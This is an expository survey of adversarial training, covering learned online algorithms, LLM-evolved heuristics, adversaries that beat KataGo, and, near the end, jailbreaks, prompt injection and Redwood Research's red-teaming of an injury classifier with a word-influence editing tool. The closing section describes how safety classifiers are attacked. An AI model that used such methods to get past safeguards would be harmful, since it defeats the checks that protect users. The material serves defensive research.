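The stored array keeps hard instances from earlier in training. In outline, the training loop is:

1. Hold the algorithm network fixed and train the adversary to produce tables with a low ratio.
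2. Add the adversary's tables to the array.
3. Train the algorithm network on tables from the array.
4. Return to the first step, and from time to time restart the adversary with new random parameters.

Training on the array, not only on the latest tables, helps keep the algorithm network from cycling like the skier who switches back and forth between two rules.

The restarts are necessary because the adversary concentrates on a single bad table. Once the algorithm network learns to handle that table, the adversary may find only small variations on it, although a completely different table would do more damage. A fresh adversary starts searching somewhere else, and a restart loses little because the array already holds the earlier discoveries.

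### Results against the known optimum

Zuzic and colleagues tested the learned algorithm on thick-z instances, which they had not supplied during training. The offline optimum is 1 per slot, so it equals the number of slots.

| Thick-z instance | MSVV | YaoLearner | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 slots | 71.83 | 70.21 | 61.44 |
| 400 slots, 20 advertisers | 277.02 | 260.48 | 221.21 |

With 100 slots, YaoLearner earned 2.3% less than MSVV and 14% more than Greedy. To do that well on thick-z, a network must hold back some advertisers' budgets that it may not need later, so it had clearly learned something like balancing. But the bids in these instances are all 0 or 1, so MSVV makes the same choices as Balance. The results therefore give little evidence of whether the network learned to weigh a higher bid against a fuller budget, which is the harder part of MSVV to discover.

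The shortfall against MSVV grew to 6% on sequences with 400 slots, which are 16 times as long as the adversary's tables and have four times as many advertisers. MSVV is a formula that works at any size, but the network seems to have learned an approximation that gets worse the further the size is from those it trained on.

The adversary can also work alone against a fixed algorithm. This is a good test of the search because the standard rules have known worst-case guarantees. Against Greedy, the adversary found instances with a ratio of 0.512, close to the true worst case of 0.5. Against MSVV, it reached 0.640, close to the guarantee of 0.632 for small bids. Gradient search from random numbers thus came within about 0.01 of results that had taken people considerable ingenuity. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper that a network can construct hard instances from scratch.

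The method also worked on ski rental, where the learned strategy had a competitive ratio of about 1.59, compared with the optimal 1.582 for a large purchase price. An instance of this much smaller problem is just the length of the season, so it tests the training of the algorithm more than the search for instances.

### Combining hard and realistic instances

An advertising company would care about ordinary days as well as the worst conceivable one. Zuzic and colleagues therefore generated instances with a power-law pattern, in which a few participants have many connections and most have few. Many real networks look like this. They trained some algorithm networks on a mixture of power-law instances and instances from the adversary. The scores below are shares of the offline optimum:

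| Algorithm | Power-law instances | Thick-z |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.993 | 0.636 |
| YaoLearner, adversarial instances only | 0.878 | 0.714 |
| YaoLearner, nine-to-one mixture of the two kinds | 0.984 | 0.708 |

Greedy is almost perfect on the power-law instances, while the network trained only adversarially loses more than 11 percentage points there. Part of the loss may come from caution, since an algorithm that saves budgets for later sometimes turns down the best bid for no benefit. But the network had also never trained on ordinary instances. The adversary's objective did not reward producing them, so nothing in training corrected poor choices on easy inputs.

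The mixture recovers most of the loss. It scores within 0.009 of Greedy on power-law instances and gives up only 0.006 on thick-z. One would expect larger losses if the two goals really conflicted. One set of parameters seems able to behave like Greedy on most inputs and become cautious when the bids resemble a hard instance. An adversary might exploit this by building an instance that looks ordinary until it is too late for caution to help. The thick-z score can't rule that out, because thick-z is only one kind of hard instance.

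### Why there is no certified ratio

None of these figures is a competitive ratio, and Zuzic and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot certify one. The learned algorithm earned only 65.1% of the optimum on an instance with 400 slots, so its ratio over all instances is at most 65.1%. Nobody has proved a lower bound for the network, whereas the guarantee for MSVV comes from a proof about its one-line formula.

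Thick-z can't be the worst instance. On a triangular instance with five advertisers who drop out in random order, no algorithm can average more than 0.687, even if it may divide slots. An algorithm that scores 0.71 on thick-z therefore handles that instance well, but some other instance must be harder for it.

One could instead report the lowest ratio that the adversary finds against the finished network. But the same adversary supplied the training instances, so the algorithm network has been trained heavily on the kind of table that the adversary tends to find. A type of instance that the adversary always misses would be missing from both the training and the test. The adversary's results against Greedy and MSVV are reassuring, but those are simple rules with well-understood weaknesses, and a neural network may fail in ways that neither of them does. A fairer estimate would come from a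 different search method, or from people trying to break the network, as in the adaptive attacks on image classifiers.

The known optimum played no part in the training, but the researchers needed it to judge the results. They could compare the score of 70.21 on thick-z with the 71.83 that MSVV earns. On an unsolved problem, they would have seen two networks settle at some ratio without knowing whether a much better algorithm existed.

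### Setting prices against an adversary that writes budgets

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Du, Huang and Wu, 2021) applied the same idea to a different online problem. A seller, such as a cloud computing company, has R identical units. Buyers arrive one at a time, each with a private budget for one unit. The seller posts a price before learning the buyer's budget, and the buyer accepts if the price is within their budget. The aim is to sell the units to the buyers with the largest budgets, so the offline optimum is the sum of the R largest budgets, which is easy to compute.

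The adversary network generates the whole sequence of budgets. The algorithm network outputs a probability for each possible price, so the algorithm is randomised. The adversary is trained to maximise the difference between the offline optimum and the algorithm's result, and the algorithm is trained to minimise it. A difference is used because it is easier to work with than a ratio. However, the instance with the biggest difference may not have the worst ratio, as with the long AdWords sequence that an algorithm handled fairly well.

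Du and colleagues calculated how much each sale is worth compared with keeping the unit, instead of using standard reinforcement learning, which learns only from the prices it tries. Suppose two units remain and the next four buyers have budgets of 1, 3, 3 and 3. Selling to the first buyer uses up a unit that could have gone to a buyer with a budget of 3, so the sale lowers the total by 2. The program can calculate this for every possible price because the whole sequence is available during training.

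For small games, they could also check their results by computing the equilibrium exactly with a linear program, which Zuzic and colleagues could not do for a 25-by-5 table. With seven buyers, three units, budgets of 2, 4 or 6 and prices of 1, 3, 5 or 7, the equilibrium difference is 3.279. After about 80,000 rounds of training, the difference between the two networks' results was close to that number.

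This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In ski rental, a skier who always buys immediately gets exactly the equilibrium ratio of 4/3 against the hardest distribution but 2 in the worst case. The linear program also covers only price lists fixed in advance, while the network can react to earlier budgets, so the true equilibrium value could be lower than 3.279.

Another of their tests is more convincing. They restricted the adversary to 25 sequences of slowly rising budgets, for which the equilibrium difference is 7.834, and checked the learned prices against every sequence. The worst difference was within 0.5 of that equilibrium value. A developer can trust this result for those 25 sequences because the check did not depend on a second network finding the worst one.

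On sequences of 100 buyers with budgets from 10 to 100, the learned algorithm had a better competitive ratio than four standard algorithms. Du and colleagues divide the optimum by the algorithm's result, so lower is better, and with few units to sell the learned algorithm's ratio was almost half that of the others. The comparison favours the learned algorithm, though. The researchers tested the standard algorithms on worst-case sequences built from theory, but tested their own on whatever sequence the adversary network produced, and there may be worse ones. The standard algorithms also assume that prices can take any value, whereas the experiment allowed only multiples of ten.

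Du and colleagues did follow the theory in one important respect, by saving the parameters from the last 1,000 rounds and choosing among them at random instead of testing only the final network. The guarantees for repeated games usually apply to this kind of average. Even so, they accept that deep learning gives no formal guarantee here. They suggest that the learned algorithm and its worst cases could instead help a human designer understand a problem.

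### A problem whose best ratio nobody knows

Bingqian Du later worked on a project that did this. In *Online Matching with Stochastic Rewards*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) chose an advertising problem in which an advertiser pays only if the user clicks. Each time the algorithm shows an advertisement, the user clicks with some probability, and the advertiser leaves after one click. Theorists had proved that no algorithm could guarantee more than 0.621 of the offline benchmark. The best known guarantee was 0.576, for a version of Balance, and it held only when all the click probabilities were equal and very small.

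The adversary builds an instance one user at a time, deciding which advertisers each user might respond to. In every round it generates 1,024 instances, keeps the 30% on which the current algorithm does worst, and learns to produce more like them. The algorithm then trains on the results and some random instances.

Zhang and colleagues found two patterns in the adversary's instances that they could state exactly. First, users arrive in groups, and everyone in a group can respond to the same advertisers. Second, each later group's set of advertisers is either contained in an earlier group's set or shares no advertisers with it. Both patterns make sense, because an algorithm that uses up the wrong advertisers early has none left to show to the later, more selective users.

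They then proved that no algorithm can beat Balance on a family of instances with these two properties. Balance's ratio on any member of the family is therefore a limit for every algorithm, so they only had to find the member where Balance does worst. Its ratio is 0.632 with one advertiser, 0.610 with three, and 0.597 with seven. The seven-advertiser case lowered the proven limit for the whole problem from 0.621 to 0.597. This result is proved mathematically, so it holds regardless of how well the networks trained.

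The algorithm side of the training produced less than the adversary side. On the adversary's last instances with equal click probabilities, the learned algorithm averaged 0.635 and Balance 0.615. With unequal probabilities, the figures were 0.614 and 0.594. No algorithm can guarantee more than 0.597, and the learned algorithm's averages are both above that, so harder instances must exist for it. The learned algorithm may well be better than Balance, but Zhang and colleagues could not summarise what it does, so they could not analyse it, and the best proven guarantee did not change.

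## Language models that write both the algorithms and the hard instances

The learned advertising algorithms were hard to analyse and did not always work well on longer sequences. A short program like MSVV can avoid both problems, and researchers now use language models to search for such programs. The adversary can also write programs that generate instances. These programs can take the number of items as an input, whereas YaoLearner's adversary could only fill in a table of fixed size.

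Programs have no useful gradient, since changing one character usually breaks the code. The search therefore works by trial and error. A language model writes a variation on an existing program, a computer runs and scores it, and the best programs become the starting points for more variations.

### How EoH improves a heuristic

EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), from 2024, is a common baseline in this work. Its language model writes only the part of an algorithm that makes the decisions. In online bin packing, the language model writes a function that scores every bin with enough room for the arriving item, and a fixed program puts the item in the bin with the highest score. Best Fit is the function that returns the negative of the space the item would leave in the bin.

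EoH keeps a population of such functions, each with a short description of its idea. It prompts the language model with a few of them and an instruction to make a particular kind of change, such as writing a completely different function, building a new one on an idea they share, or changing the constants in an existing one. It then runs the new functions on training instances and keeps the best. These instances always come from the same distribution, so the search doesn't penalise functions that fail on other kinds of instance.

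### ASRO, step by step

In January 2026, Ke and colleagues combined this search with PSRO, the version of the double oracle method that trains neural networks. Their method, ASRO, keeps one pool of solver programs and one pool of generator programs. A generator turns random seeds into instances, so each one represents a whole distribution. The score is the gap, the percentage by which a solver's cost exceeds a reference value. In each of eight rounds, ASRO does the following:

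1. Run every solver on a few instances from every generator, and enter the average gaps in a payoff matrix.
2. Solve the matrix as a zero-sum game, which gives a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Use an EoH-style search to find a solver with a low average gap against the mixture of generators, and a generator that causes a high average gap for the mixture of solvers.
4. Add both programs to the pools.

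Suppose one solver has gaps of 2% and 8% on two generators, and another has gaps of 6% and 4%. The hardest mixture uses each generator half the time, and both solvers then average 5%. A new solver with gaps of 3% and 5% averages 4%, so it is a better response to that mixture, although it isn't the best on either generator.

The matrix entries are rough estimates because each generator supplies only two to five instances. ASRO also draws at least 30% to 40% of the solvers' training instances from a basic generator, so that the solvers don't specialise too early in contrived ones.

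In one bin-packing run, a generator produced sequences that seemed easy to pack at first but left awkward gaps in the bins. This generator had most of the weight in the generators' mixed strategy, and the next solver avoided leaving gaps too small to use.

Ke and colleagues tested the final solvers on public benchmarks. For the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, the language model wrote a rule that helps a standard local search escape poor tours. For vehicle routing, it wrote a rule for choosing the next customer.

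| Test set | EoH's gap | ASRO's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, the distribution EoH trained on | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, Hard28, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Bin packing, Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| TSPLIB tours, up to 200 cities | 0.77% | 0.21% |
| TSPLIB tours, over 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Vehicle routing, set A | 20.19% | 16.85% |
| Vehicle routing, set X | 25.71% | 13.65% |

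The largest improvement is on Hard28 with the smallest items first, where EoH's heuristic was no better than Best Fit, which also has a gap of 40.02%. This order is hard because a rule that tries to fill each bin puts the small items together and has none left to put beside the large ones. For example, if six items of size 3 arrive before six of size 7 and each bin holds 10, Best Fit uses eight bins when six would do. One of ASRO's generators sorts its items by size before partly shuffling them, so training had probably already exposed this weakness. In random order, ASRO's advantage on the same benchmark is only 0.34 points.

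All these figures are averages over test sets. They show that the heuristics work better on unfamiliar kinds of instance, but they don't measure the worst case.

ASRO also used more computation than EoH. When both methods had 2,200 seconds, ASRO's lead was large on the smallest TSPLIB group, with a gap of 0.32% against 0.77%, but small on the largest, at 3.99% against 4.20%. Ke and colleagues argue that more time would not help EoH much because it soon stops improving on a fixed distribution. Even in the main experiment, the two methods have identical gaps to three decimal places on the five largest TSPLIB instances, probably because the local search ended before the learned rule could make a difference.

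### How much the pools of old programs matter

Ke and colleagues also ran a memoryless version of ASRO that kept only the latest solver and generator. On the largest TSPLIB group, its gap was 3.50%, compared with 2.82% for full ASRO in the same experiment and 4.20% for EoH. The cycle in ski rental gives a reason to expect the memoryless version to do worse than full ASRO.

Still, the memoryless version achieved about half of ASRO's improvement over EoH on the largest group and 87% of it on the smallest. Training EoH on a fixed, hand-designed mixture of five kinds of city layout gave 3.66% on the largest group. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more varied training instances, and the pools and mixed strategies add to it.

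The choice of language model mattered less than one might expect. ASRO with Llama 3 8B beat EoH with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on every TSPLIB group except the largest.

### Approximate reference values

A generator can exploit errors in the reference values. Ke and colleagues got their reference values for tours from Concorde, a program that finds provably shortest tours. For bin packing, they used the true optimum when a solver could prove it and a lower bound otherwise. For vehicle routing, they used the best routes that another program found in a limited time.

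As in RAISE, a poor lower bound can make a bin-packing instance look harder than it is. Weak reference routes make a routing instance look easier than it is. If the heuristic's routes have length 120 and the optimum is 100, but the reference program only finds routes of length 110, the measured gap is 9% instead of 20%. The generator then gets little credit for an instance that is hard for both programs. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that approximate values add noise and can hide small differences between generators.

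One result on TSPLIB has a gap of −0.9%, which would mean a tour shorter than the best one known. The best known tours for instances of this size are proven optimal, so the two lengths were probably computed with different rounding rules.

### Other ways to choose the instances

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already built a simpler loop in *ACEvo*, which they first called EALG. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote solvers and generators over 20 rounds, aiming for each side to beat the other's current programs. Ke and colleagues criticised this system for not keeping lasting pools.

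On ordinary 400-city instances, ACEvo's solver and KGLS, a hand-designed method, had similar gaps of 0.86% and 0.85%. On hard instances from ACEvo's own generator, ACEvo's gap was 5.5% and KGLS's was 7.3%. At 1,000 cities, this advantage shrank to 0.1 points. The comparison favours ACEvo because the test instances came from the loop that trained its solver. When Duan and colleagues removed the adversarial feedback, the solver's gap on hard instances rose from 8.10% to 11.43%.

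*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial and random instances as ways to improve a rule that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The rule sends small demands along their shortest paths and then optimises the rest, which can leave too little capacity for large demands. The paper compares its own system, Robusta, which uses adversarial instances, with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind method that evolves programs much as EoH does and scores them on random samples. On 1,500 held-out samples, FunSearch's heuristic had a worst shortfall from the optimum that was 14% of the original rule's, compared with 0.5% for Robusta's.

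Adversarial samples explain only part of this difference, because Robusta also wrote separate heuristics for five kinds of input and gave the language model suggestions for improvement. In tests of a single search step, choosing the inputs strategically improved the worst case by at least 20%. Karimi and colleagues never ran the tool that finds bad inputs on the new heuristics, because it needs a mathematical model of the heuristic and the language model could not write one for its own code. They instead reused inputs that were hard for the original rule. The 0.5% therefore shows that Robusta fixed old weaknesses, but the new heuristics may have others.

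*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) sorts instances into a grid by measurable features, such as how the distances between cities vary, and keeps the best heuristic for each cell instead of looking for one that works everywhere. To find new instances, the system picks two heuristics, and a language model writes a function that makes instances harder for one and easier for the other. The score is the ratio of the two heuristics' objective values. Computing it doesn't require the optimum, but as with the two agents in PAIRED, an instance on which both do equally badly gets no credit.

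At the end, MOSAIC selects a few heuristics that complement each other. The user runs them all and keeps the best solution. With five heuristics and GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the average gap on 50-city tours was 7.78%, compared with 8.26% for the best competing set of five. This approach doesn't work for online algorithms, because their decisions are final.

The new instances contributed less than the grid did. Replacing them with a fixed set raised the average gap from 9.57% to 10.24%, while removing the grid raised it to 13.12%.

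### What a constructed instance can prove

A hard instance can also prove a limit on what an algorithm can guarantee, as in the pay-per-click advertising problem. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for such instances. Their method, Co-FunSearch, uses FunSearch to write programs that produce hard instances, and people then simplify and generalise the results.

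One of their targets was Best Fit when an adversary chooses the item sizes but the items arrive in random order. Earlier work had shown that the worst ratio of Best Fit's average number of bins to the optimum lies between 1.3 and 1.7. The researchers scored each list of sizes by running Best Fit on 10,000 random orders.

The best program, written by the small open model Mistral NeMo, scored 1.497. For bins of capacity 1, it returned seven items of size 0.114, five of size 0.08, one of 0.2 and one of 0.6. An ordinary search over lists of numbers had reached 1.478, but the 13 sizes it found had no obvious pattern. The repetition in the program's list suggested a family of instances with only two sizes. For each whole number m, the bins have capacity m(m + 1), and there are m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m.

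For m = 2, the capacity is 6 and the sizes are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The best packing puts the 3s in one bin and the 2s in another, which fills both exactly. A bin containing both sizes can't be exactly full, so mixing them always requires a third bin. Best Fit always puts the first two items together, and they are the same size in 4 of the 10 possible orders. It uses two bins 40% of the time and three bins 60%, for an average of 2.6. This gives a ratio of 1.3, the same as the old bound.

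For m = 6, Best Fit avoids mixing the sizes only if the first six items are the same size, which happens in 8 of 1,716 orders, so the ratio is 1.498. As m grows, the chance of avoiding a mixture goes to zero and the ratio approaches 1.5. This proves that Best Fit can't guarantee a ratio below 1.5 when items arrive in random order. However, the optimum is only two bins, so the whole loss is one extra bin. The proof does not show that Best Fit has a ratio this high on instances that need thousands of bins.

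Nikoleit and colleagues also settled a question about the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection of items with low weight and high profit. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm considers the items one at a time and lists every selection that no other selection beats on both measures. It can be slow if an intermediate list is much longer than the final one, but in previously known examples it was at most about twice as long. FunSearch found an instance where it was 647 times as long. The researchers turned this into a family of instances whose ratio grows faster than any power of the number of items, which proved that the algorithm's running time is not always polynomial in the sizes of its input and output. A bug had made FunSearch's scoring program underestimate the length of some lists, but the proof does not rely on that program.

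For some heuristics, the method failed to find instances that people could generalise, or even to match known limits.

### Reporting the hardest instances found

Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, propose making this kind of search a routine test, so that a paper about a new algorithm would report the hardest instances found by a search with a fixed budget alongside standard benchmark results. Their own searches use general-purpose optimisers instead of language models. They study solvers that always find a provably correct answer, and they score an instance by how long a solver takes, so they need no reference value.

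They recommend trying 20 optimisers, with two runs of 15,000 instances each, and then giving each of the best few another five runs of 100,000 instances. With a somewhat smaller budget, they found a problem of scheduling ten jobs on five machines that took a leading commercial solver 239 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the hardest of 100,000 random problems.

Some of the hardness was specific to the solvers or random seeds used in the search. One logic problem took at least 12 seconds on each of the three solvers used, but only 0.63 seconds on another. One tour of 20 cities took 10 seconds with the original seeds and 1.3 seconds with new ones. Fravel and colleagues therefore measure the final times on separate seeds. This kind of search could also provide the independent test that YaoLearner lacked.

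## Go programs trained against opponents that choose every move

Go is a good test of whether repeated training can exhaust an adversary's options, because researchers have trained new adversaries against finished Go programs several times and recorded the resources each one required. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. On a board that size, a player has at most 361 points to choose from each turn, but the players' choices determine the whole course of the game. The rules determine the winner exactly, so nobody has to label the adversary's games or calculate a reference value.

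### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when this research began. It learned by self-play, playing against itself and training on the results. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With only 64 visits, recent versions of KataGo play better than any human.

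In self-play the opponent is always as strong as the program, which might remove most weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a separate network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to its parameters. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

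The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, a search that can take more than an hour for each move on a powerful home computer. Yet this adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs.

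The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures it. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds them with a connected ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

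One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

In ordinary play, the advantage is reversed. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that in the second game Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

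### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

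In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo against new adversaries. Against the December 2023 network, one adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with a trick that does not involve a ring. KataGo lets it capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary rescues a group that had seemed lost. Another adversary used a ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

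KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the two-stone trick's success rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger rings and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

Training on examples of an attack therefore worked very well against that attack. It did not teach KataGo to handle rings in general, although a person who can defend against one kind of ring can defend against nearly all of them.

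### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand requires someone to notice each weakness. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength.

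With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it was not cycling between strategies. Its training data still included games from every earlier round, similar to the pools of old programs in ASRO.

After nine rounds, the latest adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. KataGo had not yet trained against this adversary, and a tenth round would probably have stopped it, as earlier rounds had stopped its predecessors. But some ring attacks still worked after nine rounds.

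Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One started from an early network that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it developed its own ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, but the ninth adversary beat those networks too. The searches in those earlier rounds had probably become stuck, so a developer who stopped after round five or six would have overestimated KataGo's robustness.

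### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. This suggested an explanation for the weakness, since recognising a closed ring requires information from a large part of the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch, using only games it played against itself. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional.

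The transformer had the same weakness. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was correct. A deeper transformer might do better, but this one should have been able to combine information from across such a small board.

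Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between the two designs. They had the original adversary play 30 times from each of 24 positions with rings, taken from its own games. It won 70.4% of these games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. They trained both networks on the same human games, so the design seems to matter.

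But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. After training on hand-made positions, KataGo had also done well against the original adversary, but it then lost to a retrained one. So their result does not contradict Tseng and colleagues' findings, and no later work appears to report a Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries.

### Three ways to measure robustness

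Go has no perturbation set, and no program can be expected to beat every possible opponent. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three other measures.

*Human robustness* means that a program does not lose games that a person could have saved. In the test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything can hand a few of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. All the defended programs fail, because even an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring. The test also answers the objection, raised about constructed mazes, that the adversary may have built an impossible task, since a program fails only where a person would have done much better.

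*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the program it attacks. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since somebody may find a way to train the adversary with less computation. Tseng and colleagues report the adversary's training computation as a share of all the computation that went into the defended program. The table gives it in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is the computation a single V100 graphics processor does in a day.

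| Defended program | Its training cost | Adversary | Adversary's total cost | Share | Cost of adapting it to this program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Two-stone trick | 1,865 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Larger rings | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 28,296 | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 28,296 | New adversary (81% at 512 visits) | 1,401 | 5% | about 1,240 |
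| Transformer | 563 | Ring adversary | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

The total includes the compute used to train the earlier adversary that each one started from. Anyone who already has that adversary needs only the amount in the last column, which for the larger rings is less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer is the exception because its adversary took more than four times as much compute in total. This experiment therefore shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that exploiting it from scratch takes little compute.

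These shares also overstate how much compute the defense took, because most of the defended program's compute went into learning to play Go. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the adversaries took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Fixing a known weakness takes little compute, but a developer who wants to fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them also needs compute to search for them.

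*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more before each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The defended programs improve more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against these copies, so extra search does not easily correct their mistakes. Extra search does help a great deal against the two-stone trick and the new adversaries trained after the nine rounds.

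### What the defences gained

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it used a lot of search. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits, while the two new adversaries won only 4% and 5% against the defended one. There was little sign of improvement with less search. One of the new adversaries was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program.

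Training on hand-made positions also made some attacks harder to copy. The expert needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with one of the ring attacks. But with the larger rings, the expert won on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

Adversarial training modestly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the version trained for nine rounds when both had 4,096 visits, but the defended version was still far stronger than any human.

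### Why the weakness keeps returning

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by Tseng and colleagues, a KataGo developer argues that there are too many kinds of ring fight for the program to learn from a few examples. The ring can be large or small, and the stones inside it may or may not be able to survive. Either side may have more empty points left to fill, and there may be another ring inside the first. These features combine in an enormous number of ways. An adversary needs only one combination that works, and once it finds one, its training gives it little incentive to find others. Each round therefore gives KataGo many examples of one kind of ring and few of the rest.

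The results fit this account. Nearly all the successful adversaries used rings with different shapes inside them, and KataGo learned to handle each shape without learning the general rule. The two-stone trick seems to have a different cause. According to the same developer, similar shapes are common in ordinary games and almost always harmless, so the network may have learned to ignore the rule that makes this one dangerous.

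Ordinary fights in Go vary just as much, but KataGo handles them well because they come up so often in self-play, where rings are rare. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions does not explore enough. If both sides misjudge vulnerable rings as safe, neither is likely to attack one. More self-play didn't solve this in their experiments. The transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison lost more often to the original adversary as they became stronger.

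If lack of variety is the main problem, training against many more kinds of attack at once might work. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute and using methods such as PSRO, which train against a pool of different strategies. They also suggest letting the program keep learning after release, so that it can adapt while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. They did not test any of these ideas.

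## Language models trained against prompts written from scratch

People can type anything into a chatbot, so an adversary controls the whole input, much as an opponent in Go chooses all of their own moves. The rules of Go determine who won, but a person or another model has to judge whether a language model's reply is a failure, and this grader can be wrong.

Text also has no natural measure of a small change. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Developers therefore can't assume, as they do with photographs, that the correct answer stays the same for every input close to the original.

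Most of this research concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

### People writing against an injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early full experiment with unrestricted text, run at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier was meant to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. The researchers treated every injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

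They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added about 19,000 passages.

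The researchers then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure took about twice as long, but a contractor with the tool could still do it in under half an hour. The remaining failures seemed milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they used different tricks from the contractors and found more blatant injuries.

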